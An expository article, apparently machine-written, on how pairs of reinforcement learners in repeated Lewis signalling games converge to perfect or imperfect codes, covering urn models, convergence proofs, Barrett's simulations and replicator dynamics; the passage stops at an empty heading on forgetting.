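# When two learning agents in a repeated signalling game settle into a coordinated pattern, and when they do not

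## What is a repeated signalling game, and what counts as settling?

A signalling game is a model of communication between two players, one of whom knows something that the other does not. The informed player, called the sender, sends a signal, and the other player, the receiver, sees the signal and acts. Economists use these games to study job applicants and employers, biologists to study the displays animals use to court mates or deter predators, and philosophers to study how signs could acquire meanings before anyone had a language in which to agree on them. In a repeated signalling game, the same two players go through this exchange many times, and each adjusts its behaviour according to what has worked before. Some pairs settle on a code that works every time, some settle on a code that works only some of the time, and some never settle.

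### The Lewis game

The standard version goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, break a round into four steps. Chance picks a state of the world, which only the sender observes. (Economists often say "type" instead of "state", since their examples usually involve a hidden trait of the sender, such as a worker's ability.) The sender picks a signal. The receiver observes the signal and picks an act. Both players then receive their payoffs. In the simplest case, each gets one point if the act is right for the state and nothing otherwise.

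At the start, no signal is tied to any state. Signals also cost nothing to send and bind no one, so economists call them "cheap talk". A university degree, by contrast, is a costly signal, and an employer may trust it because weaker students find it harder to get. Players have a reason to lie in cheap talk when their interests differ, but in Lewis's game they want exactly the same thing, and their only difficulty is arriving at the same code. Hu and colleagues add that the players need not be aware that they are in a communication game.

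Take two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. A complete plan for the sender names a signal for each state, so there are four such plans, and likewise four for the receiver. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, work out the average payoff for every pairing, which is always the same for both players:

| Sender's plan | Receiver: signal 1 → act 1, signal 2 → act 2 | Receiver: signal 1 → act 2, signal 2 → act 1 | Receiver: always act 1 | Receiver: always act 2 |
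|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 → signal 1, state 2 → signal 2 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| State 1 → signal 2, state 2 → signal 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always signal 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always signal 2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

An equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither player can gain by changing only its own plan. It is strict if any such change leaves that player worse off. The two cells with a payoff of 1 are strict equilibria. In each, every state has its own signal and the receiver responds correctly to it. Lewis called this kind of shared code a signalling system, and economists call it a separating equilibrium. If the sender changes its plan while the receiver keeps to the code, the sender's payoff falls from 1 to ½ or 0.

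The four cells at the bottom right are also equilibria, but poor ones. They are called pooling equilibria because the sender sends the same signal in every state. The receiver does the same act after every signal, so they succeed half the time by luck. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, because the receiver ignores the signals and the sender never varies them. Changing alone would not lower the payoff either, so pooling in this game is not a strict equilibrium. The other cells worth ½ are not equilibria. For example, if the receiver is following a code and the sender always sends signal 1, the sender could double both payoffs by adopting that code. Players may also randomise. If the sender tosses a fair coin for every signal and the receiver tosses one for every act, the result is another uninformative equilibrium worth ½.

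With two states, then, a pair in equilibrium either communicates perfectly or not at all. A third state, with a third signal and a third act, opens up a middle ground. Suppose the sender sends signal 1 in both state 1 and state 2, and in state 3 sends sometimes signal 2 and sometimes signal 3. The receiver answers signals 2 and 3 with act 3. On signal 1 the receiver has to guess, and does act 1 with probability *y* and act 2 with probability 1 − *y*. The pair then succeeds with probability *y* in state 1, with probability 1 − *y* in state 2, and always in state 3. Averaged over three equally likely states this gives

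(*y* + (1 − *y*) + 1) / 3 = 2/3,

whatever the value of *y*. Guessing differently only moves the failures from one state to the other.

This is partial pooling, and neither player can improve it alone. If the sender starts to use signal 3 for state 2, the receiver still takes it to mean state 3 and chooses the wrong act. If the receiver starts to read signal 3 as state 2, it also chooses the wrong act, because the sender still uses that signal only in state 3. Like full pooling, the pattern is not strict, since the sender can switch between signals 2 and 3 without changing its payoff.

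*Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* (2015) lists all the equilibria of the three-state game, and their payoffs take only four values. The six shared codes, one for each way of matching three signals to three states, earn 1. (With *n* states and *n* signals there are *n*! such codes, and they are the only strict equilibria.) Partial pooling earns 2/3. Mixtures in which the sender splits evenly between two signals in each state, and uses each signal in two states, earn 1/2. Complete pooling earns 1/3, the same as blind guessing.

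Strictness guarantees a good code only because the players' interests coincide. Huttegger and colleagues point out that partial pooling can be strict when interests differ. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) studies a wider class of games, in which payoffs may depend on the signal as well as on the state and the act, and even full pooling can be strict. Its definition of equilibrium also requires the receiver's beliefs about the state to follow from the sender's plan by Bayes' rule after any signal that occurs with positive probability.

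### Lewis's idea of convention

Lewis designed the game to explain how words could get their meanings by convention if people had no language in which to agree on those meanings. His answer was that a convention needs no agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises his view of a convention as "an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem". Two friends who like two restaurants equally well, and care only about dining together, face such a problem every week. Once they are in the habit of meeting at one, neither has a reason to go to the other alone, although it would have served just as well. Likewise, either of the two shared codes in the table would work, but once both agents use one, neither has a reason to switch alone.

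Lewis's full definition also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone conforms and has reason to, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. Players who merely repeat what has worked have no such knowledge, and some philosophers have criticised the requirement even for people. Research on learning keeps the core idea of a pattern that sustains itself where another would also have worked, and drops the rest. It also differs from Lewis on how conventions begin. He thought that people start from an option that stands out, or from chance or agreement, and then follow precedent. Brian Skyrms, the philosopher who did most to turn Lewis's game into a theory of learning and evolution, argued that in simple signalling games no option needs to stand out, because accidents in the starting conditions are enough to select one code.

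### Adaptive players

An adaptive player changes the probabilities of its choices in response to its own results. It usually doesn't know the other player's payoffs or learning rule. Game theorists call such learning "uncoupled". *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes it as each player refining its strategy with minimal information about the game and without extensive communication or coordination with the others.

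Learning rules differ in how much information a player needs. Under Roth-Erev reinforcement learning, a player chooses each option with probability proportional to the reward it has earned so far, which requires knowing only the player's own choices and rewards. In fictitious play, a player counts the partner's past actions, uses their frequencies to predict the next one, and chooses the best reply to that prediction. The player must therefore observe the partner's actions and know its own payoffs, but doesn't need to know the partner's payoffs.

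Either way, the player faces a partner who is changing too. Fictitious play assumes that the partner draws every action from the same fixed distribution, which is false whenever the partner is also learning. It also ignores the order of actions, so a partner who alternates between two actions looks the same as one who chooses between them by tossing a coin. More sophisticated learners hold beliefs about the partner's whole strategy, including how the partner responds to them, and plan for future rounds as well as the present one. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such learners almost always end up close to equilibrium play, provided that each starts by giving some probability to the strategies actually in use. Critics replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that this condition presupposes much of the coordination the theory is meant to explain.

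### Patterns and failures

Two adaptive players may settle into a shared code, as above. They may also settle into a fixed convention, choosing the same pair of actions every round, like friends who always go to the same restaurant. Or they may alternate, taking turns getting the better outcome in a pattern of period two. Alternation matters when the players want to coordinate but disagree about how. In the game Battle of the Sexes, for example, each friend prefers a different restaurant but would rather eat together than apart.

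Settling means that the rule linking a player's situation to its choice stops changing, though the visible actions may still vary. A sender with a perfect code sends signal 1 in one round and signal 2 in the next because the state has changed, and two friends who take turns go somewhere different every week. Even the rule may still vary a little. In the partial pooling pattern, the sender's choice between signals 2 and 3 can keep changing indefinitely while the success rate stays at two in three.

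A pair can fail by settling on a bad pattern, such as pooling, partial pooling, or a convention that both players like less than another available one. For example, two hunters may settle on catching hares for a payoff of 1 each when hunting stag together would bring them 2 each. A pair can also fail by never settling, because each player's adjustment gives the other a reason to adjust again. Checking only whether behaviour has stopped changing will miss a pair stuck on a poor code, and checking only average payoffs may miss a pair that keeps cycling.

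### Senses of convergence

Mathematicians say that a learning process converges when it gets closer and closer to some pattern, but they use the word for several claims, some much stronger than others.

Since states arrive at random and players choose at random, two runs from the same starting point can end differently. A result that holds "with probability one", or "almost surely", covers every run except a set with total probability zero. A result that holds "with positive probability" covers some share of runs, which may be small. For reinforcement learners in the Lewis game, Hu and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the pair's expected payoff converges and its behaviour approaches the set of equilibria. They prove that particular final patterns, including flawed ones, arise only with positive probability.

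Convergence is global if the learners settle from any starting point, and local if they settle only when they start close enough to the pattern. A pattern's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends in that pattern. A local result guarantees that the basin includes the starting points near the pattern, but the basin may be a small share of all possible starting points.

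There is also the question of what converges. Let *x*ₜ be the players' strategies in round *t*. Last-iterate convergence means that *x*ₜ itself approaches the pattern. Average-iterate convergence means only that the running average

(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₜ) / *t*

does so. If the strategies settle, their average settles with them, but Cai and colleagues stress that the converse fails, and that the last iterate is what the players really do. The two distinctions can cut across each other, as in the results of Sahitaj and colleagues. Near any strict separating equilibrium they obtain last-iterate convergence for two standard families of gradient-based rules, but only locally. For a narrower class of games with a single equilibrium they obtain global convergence, but only of the average.

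Matching pennies, a game without signals, shows how average play can settle while play itself does not. Each player shows Heads or Tails. One player, the matcher, wins if the coins agree, and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probability. Suppose both use fictitious play, and at first the matcher expects Tails and the opponent expects Heads. Both then play Tails, and the matcher wins. After seeing enough Tails, the opponent switches to Heads and starts winning. After seeing enough Heads, the matcher switches to Heads as well. The opponent then goes back to Tails, the matcher eventually follows, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle takes longer than the last because the players' forecasts average the whole past, so it takes more and more new rounds to change them.

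Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, ran this example for 20,000 steps, over which each player showed Heads with a frequency of 0.5025, very near the equilibrium value of one half. Yet in every round each player made a definite choice that an opponent who foresaw it could have beaten with certainty. He also ran the same learning rule on a coordination game in which matching on one action pays 3, matching on the other pays 1 and failing to match pays nothing. Both players chose the better action from the first step and never left it. Since the learning rule was the same, the difference in outcomes comes from the game.

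Even the average may fail to settle. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), when one player has only two actions, fictitious play always ends in either a fixed pair of actions or a four-step cycle. The averages converge to an equilibrium on a stable four-step cycle, but they may not on longer cycles.

Average behaviour can also make a coordinated pair look uncoordinated. A pair might use one shared code for a thousand rounds, switch together to the opposite code for the next thousand, and keep alternating. It would succeed in every round except when switching. Over the long run, though, the sender would use each signal equally often in each state, and the receiver would answer each signal equally often with each act. Two players who followed those averages independently would succeed only half the time, because averaging each player separately loses the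 information that they switched together.

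## Do two simple reinforcement learners always find a shared code?

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) proved in *Learning to signal* that two players who merely repeat what has worked will reach a shared code with probability one in the simplest Lewis game, which has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. Both players start at random and change their behaviour at the same time. They don't agree on a code beforehand, and the sender doesn't keep to one code while the receiver learns it.

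### The urn model

The theorem concerns the Roth-Erev rule, under which a player's probability of choosing an option is proportional to what that option has earned. Alvin Roth and Ido Erev tested the rule against human behaviour in experiments. In *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, Barrett and Zollman (2008) give every option a starting weight of 1, so that a player may try it before it has earned anything. Each payoff then adds to the weight of the option that earned it.

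It is easier to picture the weights as balls in urns. The sender has one urn for each state, and the balls in it carry the names of signals. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and the balls in it carry the names of acts. To keep states and signals apart, call the signals A and B. At the start, each of the four urns holds one ball of each kind. A round then goes as follows:

1. Chance picks state 1 or state 2 with equal probability.
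2. The sender draws a ball at random from the urn for that state and sends the signal named on it.
3. The receiver draws a ball at random from the urn for that signal and does the act named on it.
4. Both players put their balls back. If the act was right for the state, each also adds another ball of the same kind to the same urn.

A failure changes nothing, since the rule has no punishment and no forgetting. Each new success also has less effect as old ones accumulate. In an urn with one ball of each of two kinds, adding a ball raises the chance of drawing that kind from 1/2 to 2/3. In an urn with 500 of each, it raises the chance from 0.5 to about 0.5005. The players therefore change quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

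Researchers still use these urns as a standard model of learning to signal, for example in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025).

### Two rounds by hand

At the start, each draw is equally likely to go either way, so the receiver picks the right act half the time. Suppose the first success comes in state 1, with signal A and act 1. The sender's urn for state 1 now holds two A balls and one B ball, and the receiver's urn for signal A holds two balls for act 1 and one for act 2. The other two urns are unchanged.

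If state 1 comes up next, the sender sends A with probability 2/3 and the receiver answers with act 1 with probability 2/3, which gives a 4/9 chance of success through A. The sender sends B with probability 1/3, and the receiver then does act 1 half the time, which adds 1/6 for a total of 11/18. If state 2 comes up, the chance of success is 1/2 × 1/3 through A plus 1/2 × 1/2 through B, or 5/12. The average for the two states is 37/72, or about 0.514. The first success has made the pair better at state 1 and worse at state 2, with a small net gain.

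There is a shorter way to get this number. The sender adds an A ball to the urn for state 1 exactly when the receiver adds an act 1 ball to the urn for signal A, so the receiver's urns always mirror the sender's. Four numbers describe everything. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of A and B balls in the sender's urn for state 1, and *c* and *d* the numbers of A and B balls in the urn for state 2. Hu and colleagues define a quantity that they call the communication potential:

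*H* = *a*² / ((*a*+*b*)(*a*+*c*)) + *b*² / ((*a*+*b*)(*b*+*d*)) + *c*² / ((*c*+*d*)(*a*+*c*)) + *d*² / ((*c*+*d*)(*b*+*d*)).

Each term of *H* corresponds to one link between a state and a signal. In the first term, *a*/(*a*+*b*) is the chance that the sender sends A in state 1, and *a*/(*a*+*c*) is the chance that the receiver answers A with act 1. Their product is the chance of succeeding in state 1 through signal A. The pair's chance of success is therefore *H* divided by the number of states. After the first success, *a* = 2 and the others are 1, so *H* = 4/9 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/4 = 37/36, and the pair's chance of success is half that, 37/72.

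The next round can go five ways:

| Next round | Probability | *H* afterwards | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, signal A, act 1 again | 16/72 | 17/16 | 17/32 |
| State 2, signal B, act 2 | 9/72 | 10/9 | 5/9 |
| State 1, signal B, act 1 | 6/72 | 1 | 1/2 |
| State 2, signal A, act 2 | 6/72 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Failure | 35/72 | 37/36 | 37/72 |

The best outcome is a success with signal B in state 2, which gives each state its own signal. Two of the outcomes are successes that leave the pair worse off, because they strengthen a link that conflicts with the first one. *H* can fall in a particular round, but its expected value rises, here from about 1.028 to about 1.041, and the proof depends on that expected rise.

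### The theorem and its proof

Argiento and colleagues proved that the fraction of rounds in which the pair succeeds tends to 1 with probability 1. The pair approaches either the code "A for state 1, B for state 2" or the opposite code, each with probability 1/2. The pair also converges to one of these codes if the urns start with other contents, but the two codes may no longer be equally likely.

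The method of proof is to replace the random process with a smooth one that is easier to follow, and then to check that the randomness doesn't spoil the conclusion. The starting point is the expected change in a single round. Let *N* be the total number of balls in the sender's urns, and let *s* be one link's share of them, so that *s* = *a*/*N* for the link between state 1 and signal A. A success through that link raises its share, a success through any other link lowers it, and a failure leaves it alone. When Hu and colleagues add up these possibilities, they get

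expected change in *s* = *s* (*e* − *H*) / (2(*N* + 1)).

Here *e* is what they call the link's efficiency, which for the same link is *aN* / ((*a*+*b*)(*a*+*c*)). *H* is the average efficiency of all the links, weighted by their shares. (With more than two states, the number of states replaces the 2.) Links that are more efficient than average tend to grow, as fitter species do in models of evolution. After the first success in the example, the average efficiency is 37/36. The link that has just succeeded has an efficiency of 10/9. The link between state 2 and signal B has never succeeded, but its efficiency is higher, at 5/4, because signal A has begun to stand for state 1, which makes B the better signal for state 2.

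The steps in this formula shrink roughly like 1/*N*, and the total *N* keeps growing because the pair's chance of success never falls below one half. As the steps shrink, the shares follow more and more closely the path given by a set of differential equations, d*s*/d*t* = *s*(*e* − *H*), one for each link. This technique, called stochastic approximation, requires steps that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the process can always move as far as it needs to, however late it is. The sum of the squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, is finite, so the combined effect of all future randomness shrinks over time.

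A Lyapunov function, a quantity that the learning process can change in only one direction, can rule out endless cycling. Hu and colleagues show that *H* is one. Along any solution of the equation, the rate of change of *H* is a weighted sum of the squared differences in efficiency between links that share a state or a signal. This rate is never negative, so the process cannot cycle, since *H* would have to come back down. Their Theorem 2.1 extends this from the smooth equation to the urns themselves. Whatever the urns contain, the expected value of *H* after the next round is at least its present value. Since *H* also cannot exceed the number of states or the number of signals, whichever is smaller, it must converge with probability one.

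Once *H* converges, the shares must approach points where *H* has no drift. If they kept returning to a region where the upward drift is not close to zero, each visit would take many small steps and raise *H* by at least some fixed amount on average. Infinitely many visits would then carry *H* past its upper bound, which is impossible.

Such points are not always rest points of the equation. A pair with a perfect code may, by luck, have had 60% of its successes in state 1. *H* is then already at its maximum, but the shares are still moving, because the two states are equally likely and the 60% will drift back to 50%. Hu and colleagues therefore needed a further argument to prove their Theorem 2.2, that the shares approach the set of rest points with probability one.

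In the two-state game, the rest points are the two codes and every point where *ad* = *bc*. Argiento and colleagues used computer algebra to confirm that there are no others. Their proof, which came before the one by Hu and colleagues, used the Lyapunov function *Q*², where *Q* = *ad* − *bc* and the letters stand for shares instead of numbers of balls. In this game, the function *H* from the proof by Hu and colleagues equals 1 + *Q*²/*D*, where *D* is the product of the four totals (*a*+*b*), (*c*+*d*), (*a*+*c*) and (*b*+*d*), again in shares. When *Q* is zero, the sender uses signal A equally often in both states, so the signals carry no information and the pair succeeds half the time. The four shares add up to 1, so one can plot them as a point in a tetrahedron. The points where *Q* is zero form a curved surface with one code on each side.

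The pair starts on this surface, since *Q* is zero when the urns hold one ball of each kind. If the players followed the differential equation exactly, they would never move, so they need the randomness of the draws to get started.

The last step is to show that the pair cannot end up on the surface. The equation pushes *Q* away from zero, so the surface is unstable. Instability alone is not enough to prove this, because a process might still happen to balance there forever. But at any round *n*, there is a probability of at least one half that the draws will later move *Q* away from zero by an amount of the order of 1/√*n*. From there, *Q* has a fixed positive chance of never coming back much closer to zero. Because both statements hold in every round, whatever has happened before, the probability of settling on the inner part of the surface is zero.

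This argument fails at the edges of the surface, where one signal has almost dropped out of use or the receiver has almost given up one of the acts. The draws hardly vary there, so there is too little randomness to push the pair away. Argiento and colleagues describe this as the trickiest part of the proof. They compare the process to a Pólya urn, in which every ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. The proportion of each colour in the urn settles to a random value, but never to 0 or 1. In the signalling game, the proportion of successes that come in state 1 if anything tends to move towards one half, so it cannot settle at 0 or 1 either. The same holds for the proportion of successes that use signal A, so neither signal can fall out of use and only the two codes remain.

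These last steps would probably take most of the effort in adapting the method to another game or learning rule. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues point out in *Some dynamics of signaling games* that the standard theorems about avoiding unstable rest points don't apply here, because in signalling games these points form surfaces instead of standing alone. Discontinuities in the differential equation also made the general proof of convergence technically hard.

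### How long does it take?

The theorem puts no limit on how long the pair may take to settle on a code, and a rough calculation shows that it can take very long. Suppose each urn holds *a* balls that fit the code that eventually wins and *b* balls that fit the other code. A success requires both players to draw the same kind of ball, so, ignoring chance, *a* grows at a rate proportional to *a*² and *b* at a rate proportional to *b*². The difference 1/*b* − 1/*a* therefore stays constant.

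If a pair has 5 balls for one code and 4 for the other in each urn, the constant is 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20, so *b* levels off at 20 as *a* grows without limit. The pair will have a 90% chance of success after about 700 successes, 99% after about 7,900 and 99.9% after about 80,000. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about ten times as many successes. An unlucky pair, whose early successes were split almost evenly between the two codes, takes far longer. With 510 balls for one code and 490 for the other in each urn, it will need about 450,000 successes to reach 90% and about five million to reach 99%, because it has to outweigh all those early successes.

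Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, simulated the two-state game 1,000 times for a million rounds each. The success rate over all rounds was typically above 99.9%, but in three runs it was still below 80%. Barrett found that these runs also approached a code eventually, as the theorem later guaranteed.

Even a successful pair goes on making mistakes, because the wrong balls never leave the urns. Barrett reports one run of a three-state game in which, after a million rounds, the sender's urn for the first state held 333,688 balls for the right signal and 5 for the other two. Given the contents of all six urns, the chance of failure in the next round was about 1 in 16,000. Hu and colleagues prove that, with positive probability, the wrong links succeed only finitely often, which fits the calculation in which *b* levels off. In that case, the chance of failure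 keeps falling towards zero without reaching it.

Other simple learners can be much faster. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021) reports simulations of players who keep a choice while it works and change it only after several failures in a row. With two states, these pairs coordinated almost perfectly after about 90 rounds. The urn model is slow because it never discounts old successes, so a lucky guess in the first round counts as much as a recent one.

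Slow learning also makes simulations hard to interpret. A pair that is still doing badly after a million rounds may be stuck for ever, or it may be on its way to a code. Barrett warns that a run's failure to meet a target doesn't prove that it never will. In his four-state game, the share of runs with a success rate below 80% fell from 95% after 1,000 rounds to 32% after 10,000, 22% after a million and 19% after a hundred million, though he ran only 100 trials of that last length. Most of the early failures were only slow, and the later figures suggest that the remaining pairs were stuck. In 2009, Argiento and colleagues thought convergence was slow enough to leave some doubt about this, and they listed as an open problem whether pairs could really end in a partly successful pattern. Hu and colleagues later proved that they can.

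### Unequal odds and more states

The theorem also requires the two states to be equally likely. Suppose instead that state 1 comes up 60% of the time, and that the signals don't yet mean anything. Act 1 is then right more often than act 2, whatever the signal, so the receiver's urns begin to fill with balls for act 1. The more often the receiver does act 1, the less often the pair succeeds in state 2, and the less the sender learns about what to send there. The comparison with the Pólya urn no longer holds, because near the uninformative surface the proportion of successes that come in state 1 drifts towards 1, which it had no tendency to do with equal odds.

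In simulations of the two-state game, Argiento and colleagues found that when one state was more common than the other, reinforcement learners could end up with a receiver who ignores the signal and always does the act that suits the more common state. They had no proof for this case. Huttegger and colleagues report that a similar result has been proven for the replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in very large populations. Barrett and Zollman attribute the problem to the lack of any penalty for failure. Always acting on the more common state succeeds fairly often, and failures do not weaken the habit.

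With three states, unequal odds make a perfect code much less likely. Barrett ran 100 simulations of a million rounds for each of several sets of odds. When the states were equally likely, 92 pairs reached a perfect code. This fell to 69 pairs at odds of 30:30:40, 42 at 25:25:50, 12 at 20:20:60, and none at 10:10:80. With those last odds, 63 pairs ended with a success rate of about 90% and the other 37 with about 80%, which a receiver could get by ignoring the signals and always acting on the most common state. Some of these pairs may have been learning slowly rather than stuck, but even the rarest states came up about 100,000 times in each run.

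A different reinforcement rule, in which players make a sequence of yes-or-no decisions, always reaches an optimal code in games with equal numbers of states and signals, even when some states are more likely than others. Shearer proves this in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*.

Most of the proof still works with more than two states, since Theorems 2.1 and 2.2 hold for any number of equally likely states and any number of signals. But the last step gives a different result. In the two-state game, every rest point other than the two codes is unstable, while with three or more states, some imperfect rest points are stable enough that a pair of learners can stay at them permanently.

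## Why do pairs get stuck on an imperfect code, and which learning rules free them?

Two urn learners get stuck when improving their code would require both to change at the same time. The urn rule reinforces only what succeeds, and a change by one player alone fails, so neither learns to make it.

### The patterns that can trap a pair

Picture the states in one column and the signals in another, with a line between a state and a signal if the pair goes on using that link successfully for ever. A perfect code is a set of separate lines, one for each state. The partial pooling pattern of the three-state game looks like this:

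```
state 1 ---+
           +--- signal A
state 2 ---+

           +--- signal B
state 3 ---+
           +--- signal C
```

Hu and colleagues call a state with several signals a synonym, and a signal used for several states an informational bottleneck. Here state 3 is a synonym and signal A is a bottleneck. Synonyms use up signals that other states need, and bottlenecks force the receiver to guess.

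Their Theorem 2.3 covers every pattern in which each state and each signal has at least one line, and no line belongs to both a synonym and a bottleneck. Each connected group in such a pattern therefore has only one state or only one signal. When the states are equally likely, the pair has a positive probability of ending in any of these patterns, with links outside the pattern succeeding only finitely often.

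The drawing also gives the success rate. If a group has one state, the receiver always does the right act, so the chance of success in that state is 1. If a group has one signal and several states, the receiver's chances of choosing the various acts add up to 1, and so do the chances of success in those states. Each group therefore adds exactly 1 to the total over all states, and

chance of success = number of groups / number of states.

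The same result follows from the potential *H*. At a rest point, every link's efficiency equals *H*. In a group with a single signal, each link's efficiency is 1 divided by that signal's share of all successes, so the group's share is 1/*H*. The same is true of a group with a single state. Since the groups' shares add up to 1, *H* equals the number of groups.

With three states and three signals, 15 patterns satisfy the theorem. Six are perfect codes, with three groups. The other nine have two groups and a success rate of 2/3. In each of these, one signal serves two states and the remaining state has two signals, with three choices for the signal and three for the state. A single group is impossible because it would leave some state or signal without a line. This fits Barrett's simulations, in which every three-state pair that failed approached a success rate of about 2/3, never 1/3.

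In the worst case for *n* states, one signal serves *n* − 1 states and the remaining state uses the other *n* − 1 signals, so the pair succeeds only 2/*n* of the time. Barrett, writing before the theorem, observed that his pairs never approached a rate below one half and conjectured that this was true for any number of states. The theorem refutes the conjecture for five or more states, since pairs have a positive probability of approaching a rate of 2/5 with five states and 1/4 with eight. Such outcomes must be rare, though, because only one of his 1,000 eight-state pairs had a success rate below 62.5%.

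Theorem 2.3 does not give the probability of each pattern or, by itself, rule out other patterns. But Hu and colleagues also show that any other rest point is unstable if all states and signals stay in use. Suppose states 1 and 2 each use both signal A and signal B. If chance makes A slightly more common in state 1, A becomes the better signal for state 1 and B the better signal for state 2, so the difference grows, as it does in the two-state game.

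### Why the pair cannot get out

Barrett gives the contents of the urns after a million rounds for one three-state pair that got stuck. With his states and signals relabelled to match the drawing, the sender's urns held:

| | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 206,214 | 1 | 1 |
| State 2 | 126,805 | 2 | 1 |
| State 3 | 3 | 186,293 | 146,829 |

The two groups had almost equal numbers of successes, about 333,000 each, as the calculation with *H* predicts. The pair could reach a perfect code by using signal C for state 2. For that link to succeed, state 2 must come up, the sender must draw the only C ball among 126,808, and the receiver must draw the only act 2 ball among the 146,831 in the urn for signal C. The chance of all three happening in the next round is about one in 56 billion.

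Waiting doesn't help much, because both urns keep growing and the chance shrinks with the square of the number of rounds. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, so the chances over all future rounds add up to only about one in 56,000. Hu and colleagues use the same fact to prove that, once a pair is close enough to one of these patterns, the probability that no outside link ever succeeds again is greater than zero.

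### How often it happens

Barrett simulated 1,000 pairs for a million rounds in each of three games. Every urn started with one ball of each kind, and the states were equally likely. He counted a run as a failure if the pair succeeded in fewer than 80% of all its rounds. The failure rate was 9.6% with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight.

The last figure must use a different cutoff, because an eight-state pair with seven groups succeeds 87.5% of the time and would pass the 80% test. In Barrett's more detailed results, 59.4% is the share of pairs below 87.5%. In all, 54.8% of the eight-state pairs had a success rate between 75% and 87.5%, which suggests that most of the stuck pairs were only one group short of a perfect code.

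Spare signals make the trap much rarer. In smaller samples of 200 runs, 12% of pairs with three states and three signals failed, but only 1.5% failed with a fourth signal and none with a fifth. With four states, the failure rate fell from 18.5% with four signals to 3% with five and 1.5% with six. A spare signal gives the pair another chance to settle on a separate signal for a neglected state. Under the theorem, failure still has a positive probability however many signals there are, so no failures in 200 runs means only that failure is rare.

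### Unequal odds

In the two-state game, agents can get stuck only when one state is more likely than the other. Suppose state 1 comes up 60% of the time and receivers always do act 1. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, considers how a few newcomers would do in such a population. Senders who signal the state do no better or worse than the rest, because the receivers ignore them. Receivers who respond to the signals succeed only 50% of the time on average, because most senders' signals carry no information. The other receivers succeed 60% of the time, so the newcomers die out. If the states were equally likely, the others would also succeed only 50% of the time, and the receivers who respond to signals could survive until enough senders joined them.

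When several states share one signal and one of them is more common than the others, its act is rewarded more often and gradually takes over the receiver's urn for that signal. Of the states in that group, the pair then succeeds only in the most common one. At odds of 20:20:60, a pair that always fails in one of the rare states succeeds 80% of the time, and a pair that always acts on the common state succeeds 60% of the time. In Barrett's 100 runs at those odds, 80 pairs reached the 80% rate and 8 reached the 60% rate.

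Pairs are more likely to get stuck as the odds become more unequal, but stuck pairs fail less often. At 90:10, a pair that ignores its signals fails in only one round out of ten.

### Evolution in large populations

Biologists and game theorists have studied the same game in very large populations, using the replicator dynamics. Each member of the population has a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common:

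rate of change of a strategy's share = share × (its payoff − the average payoff).

Huttegger and colleagues review two versions of the model. In one, senders and receivers form separate populations. In the other, everyone plays both roles, and a strategy combines a sender's plan with a receiver's plan, which gives 729 strategies in the three-state game. Since sender and receiver always earn the same, the average payoff never falls, and every population comes to rest rather than cycling, though it can stop at a bad code.

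With two equally likely states and separate populations, almost every starting point leads to a shared code. If the states are not equally likely, or there are more than two, an open set of starting points leads elsewhere, so a population that starts at random has a positive probability of not reaching a shared code. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, had already concluded that partial communication can evolve with positive probability.

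Pawlowitsch (2006), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, identified the codes that can persist as those that are neutrally stable, meaning that a rare new strategy may do as well as the established one but has no advantage that would make it spread. In a neutrally stable code, two states may share a signal, or two signals may share a state, but two signals cannot both be used for the same two states. A code is also not neutrally stable if it has an unused signal and a state that receivers never infer, because a few newcomers could start using that signal for that state. Hu and colleagues show that, when every signal and act is still in use, the neutrally stable codes are the same as the stable rest points of urn learning, so learners can get stuck on the same imperfect codes.

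In the replicator dynamics, the partial pooling patterns form a continuous set, because receivers can divide their guesses in any proportion and senders can do the same with their synonyms. A population that starts near this set usually stays near it, but Huttegger and colleagues point out that some starting points arbitrarily close to the set lead away from it. Populations can escape at the corners of the set, where the receivers have stopped choosing one act and the senders have stopped using one of the synonyms, because one signal is then unused and one state lacks a signal of its own.

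Payoffs are the same everywhere on a set of partial pooling patterns, so selection cannot move a population along it, and even a weak additional force can change the outcome. Huttegger and colleagues add mutation, with every strategy turning into each of the others at a small constant rate. Every population still comes to rest near an equilibrium of the original game. In the three-state game, at least one rest point remains near each set of partial pooling patterns, but it is unstable at any mutation rate.

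Mutation is less reliable when there are two states and one is more likely than the other. If receivers mutate at least as often as senders, almost every population reaches a shared code. If receivers mutate much less often than senders, there is a stable rest point at which nearly all receivers ignore the signals. This is probably because receivers who try out responses give senders a reason to signal accurately, whereas random changes among senders only make the signals less informative.

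Urn learners also behave randomly, but each random draw changes the urns less as they fill. Barrett found that adding noise to the sender's signals did not free stuck pairs. To free them, the random changes had to stay in proportion to the total weight in the urns.

### Forgetting

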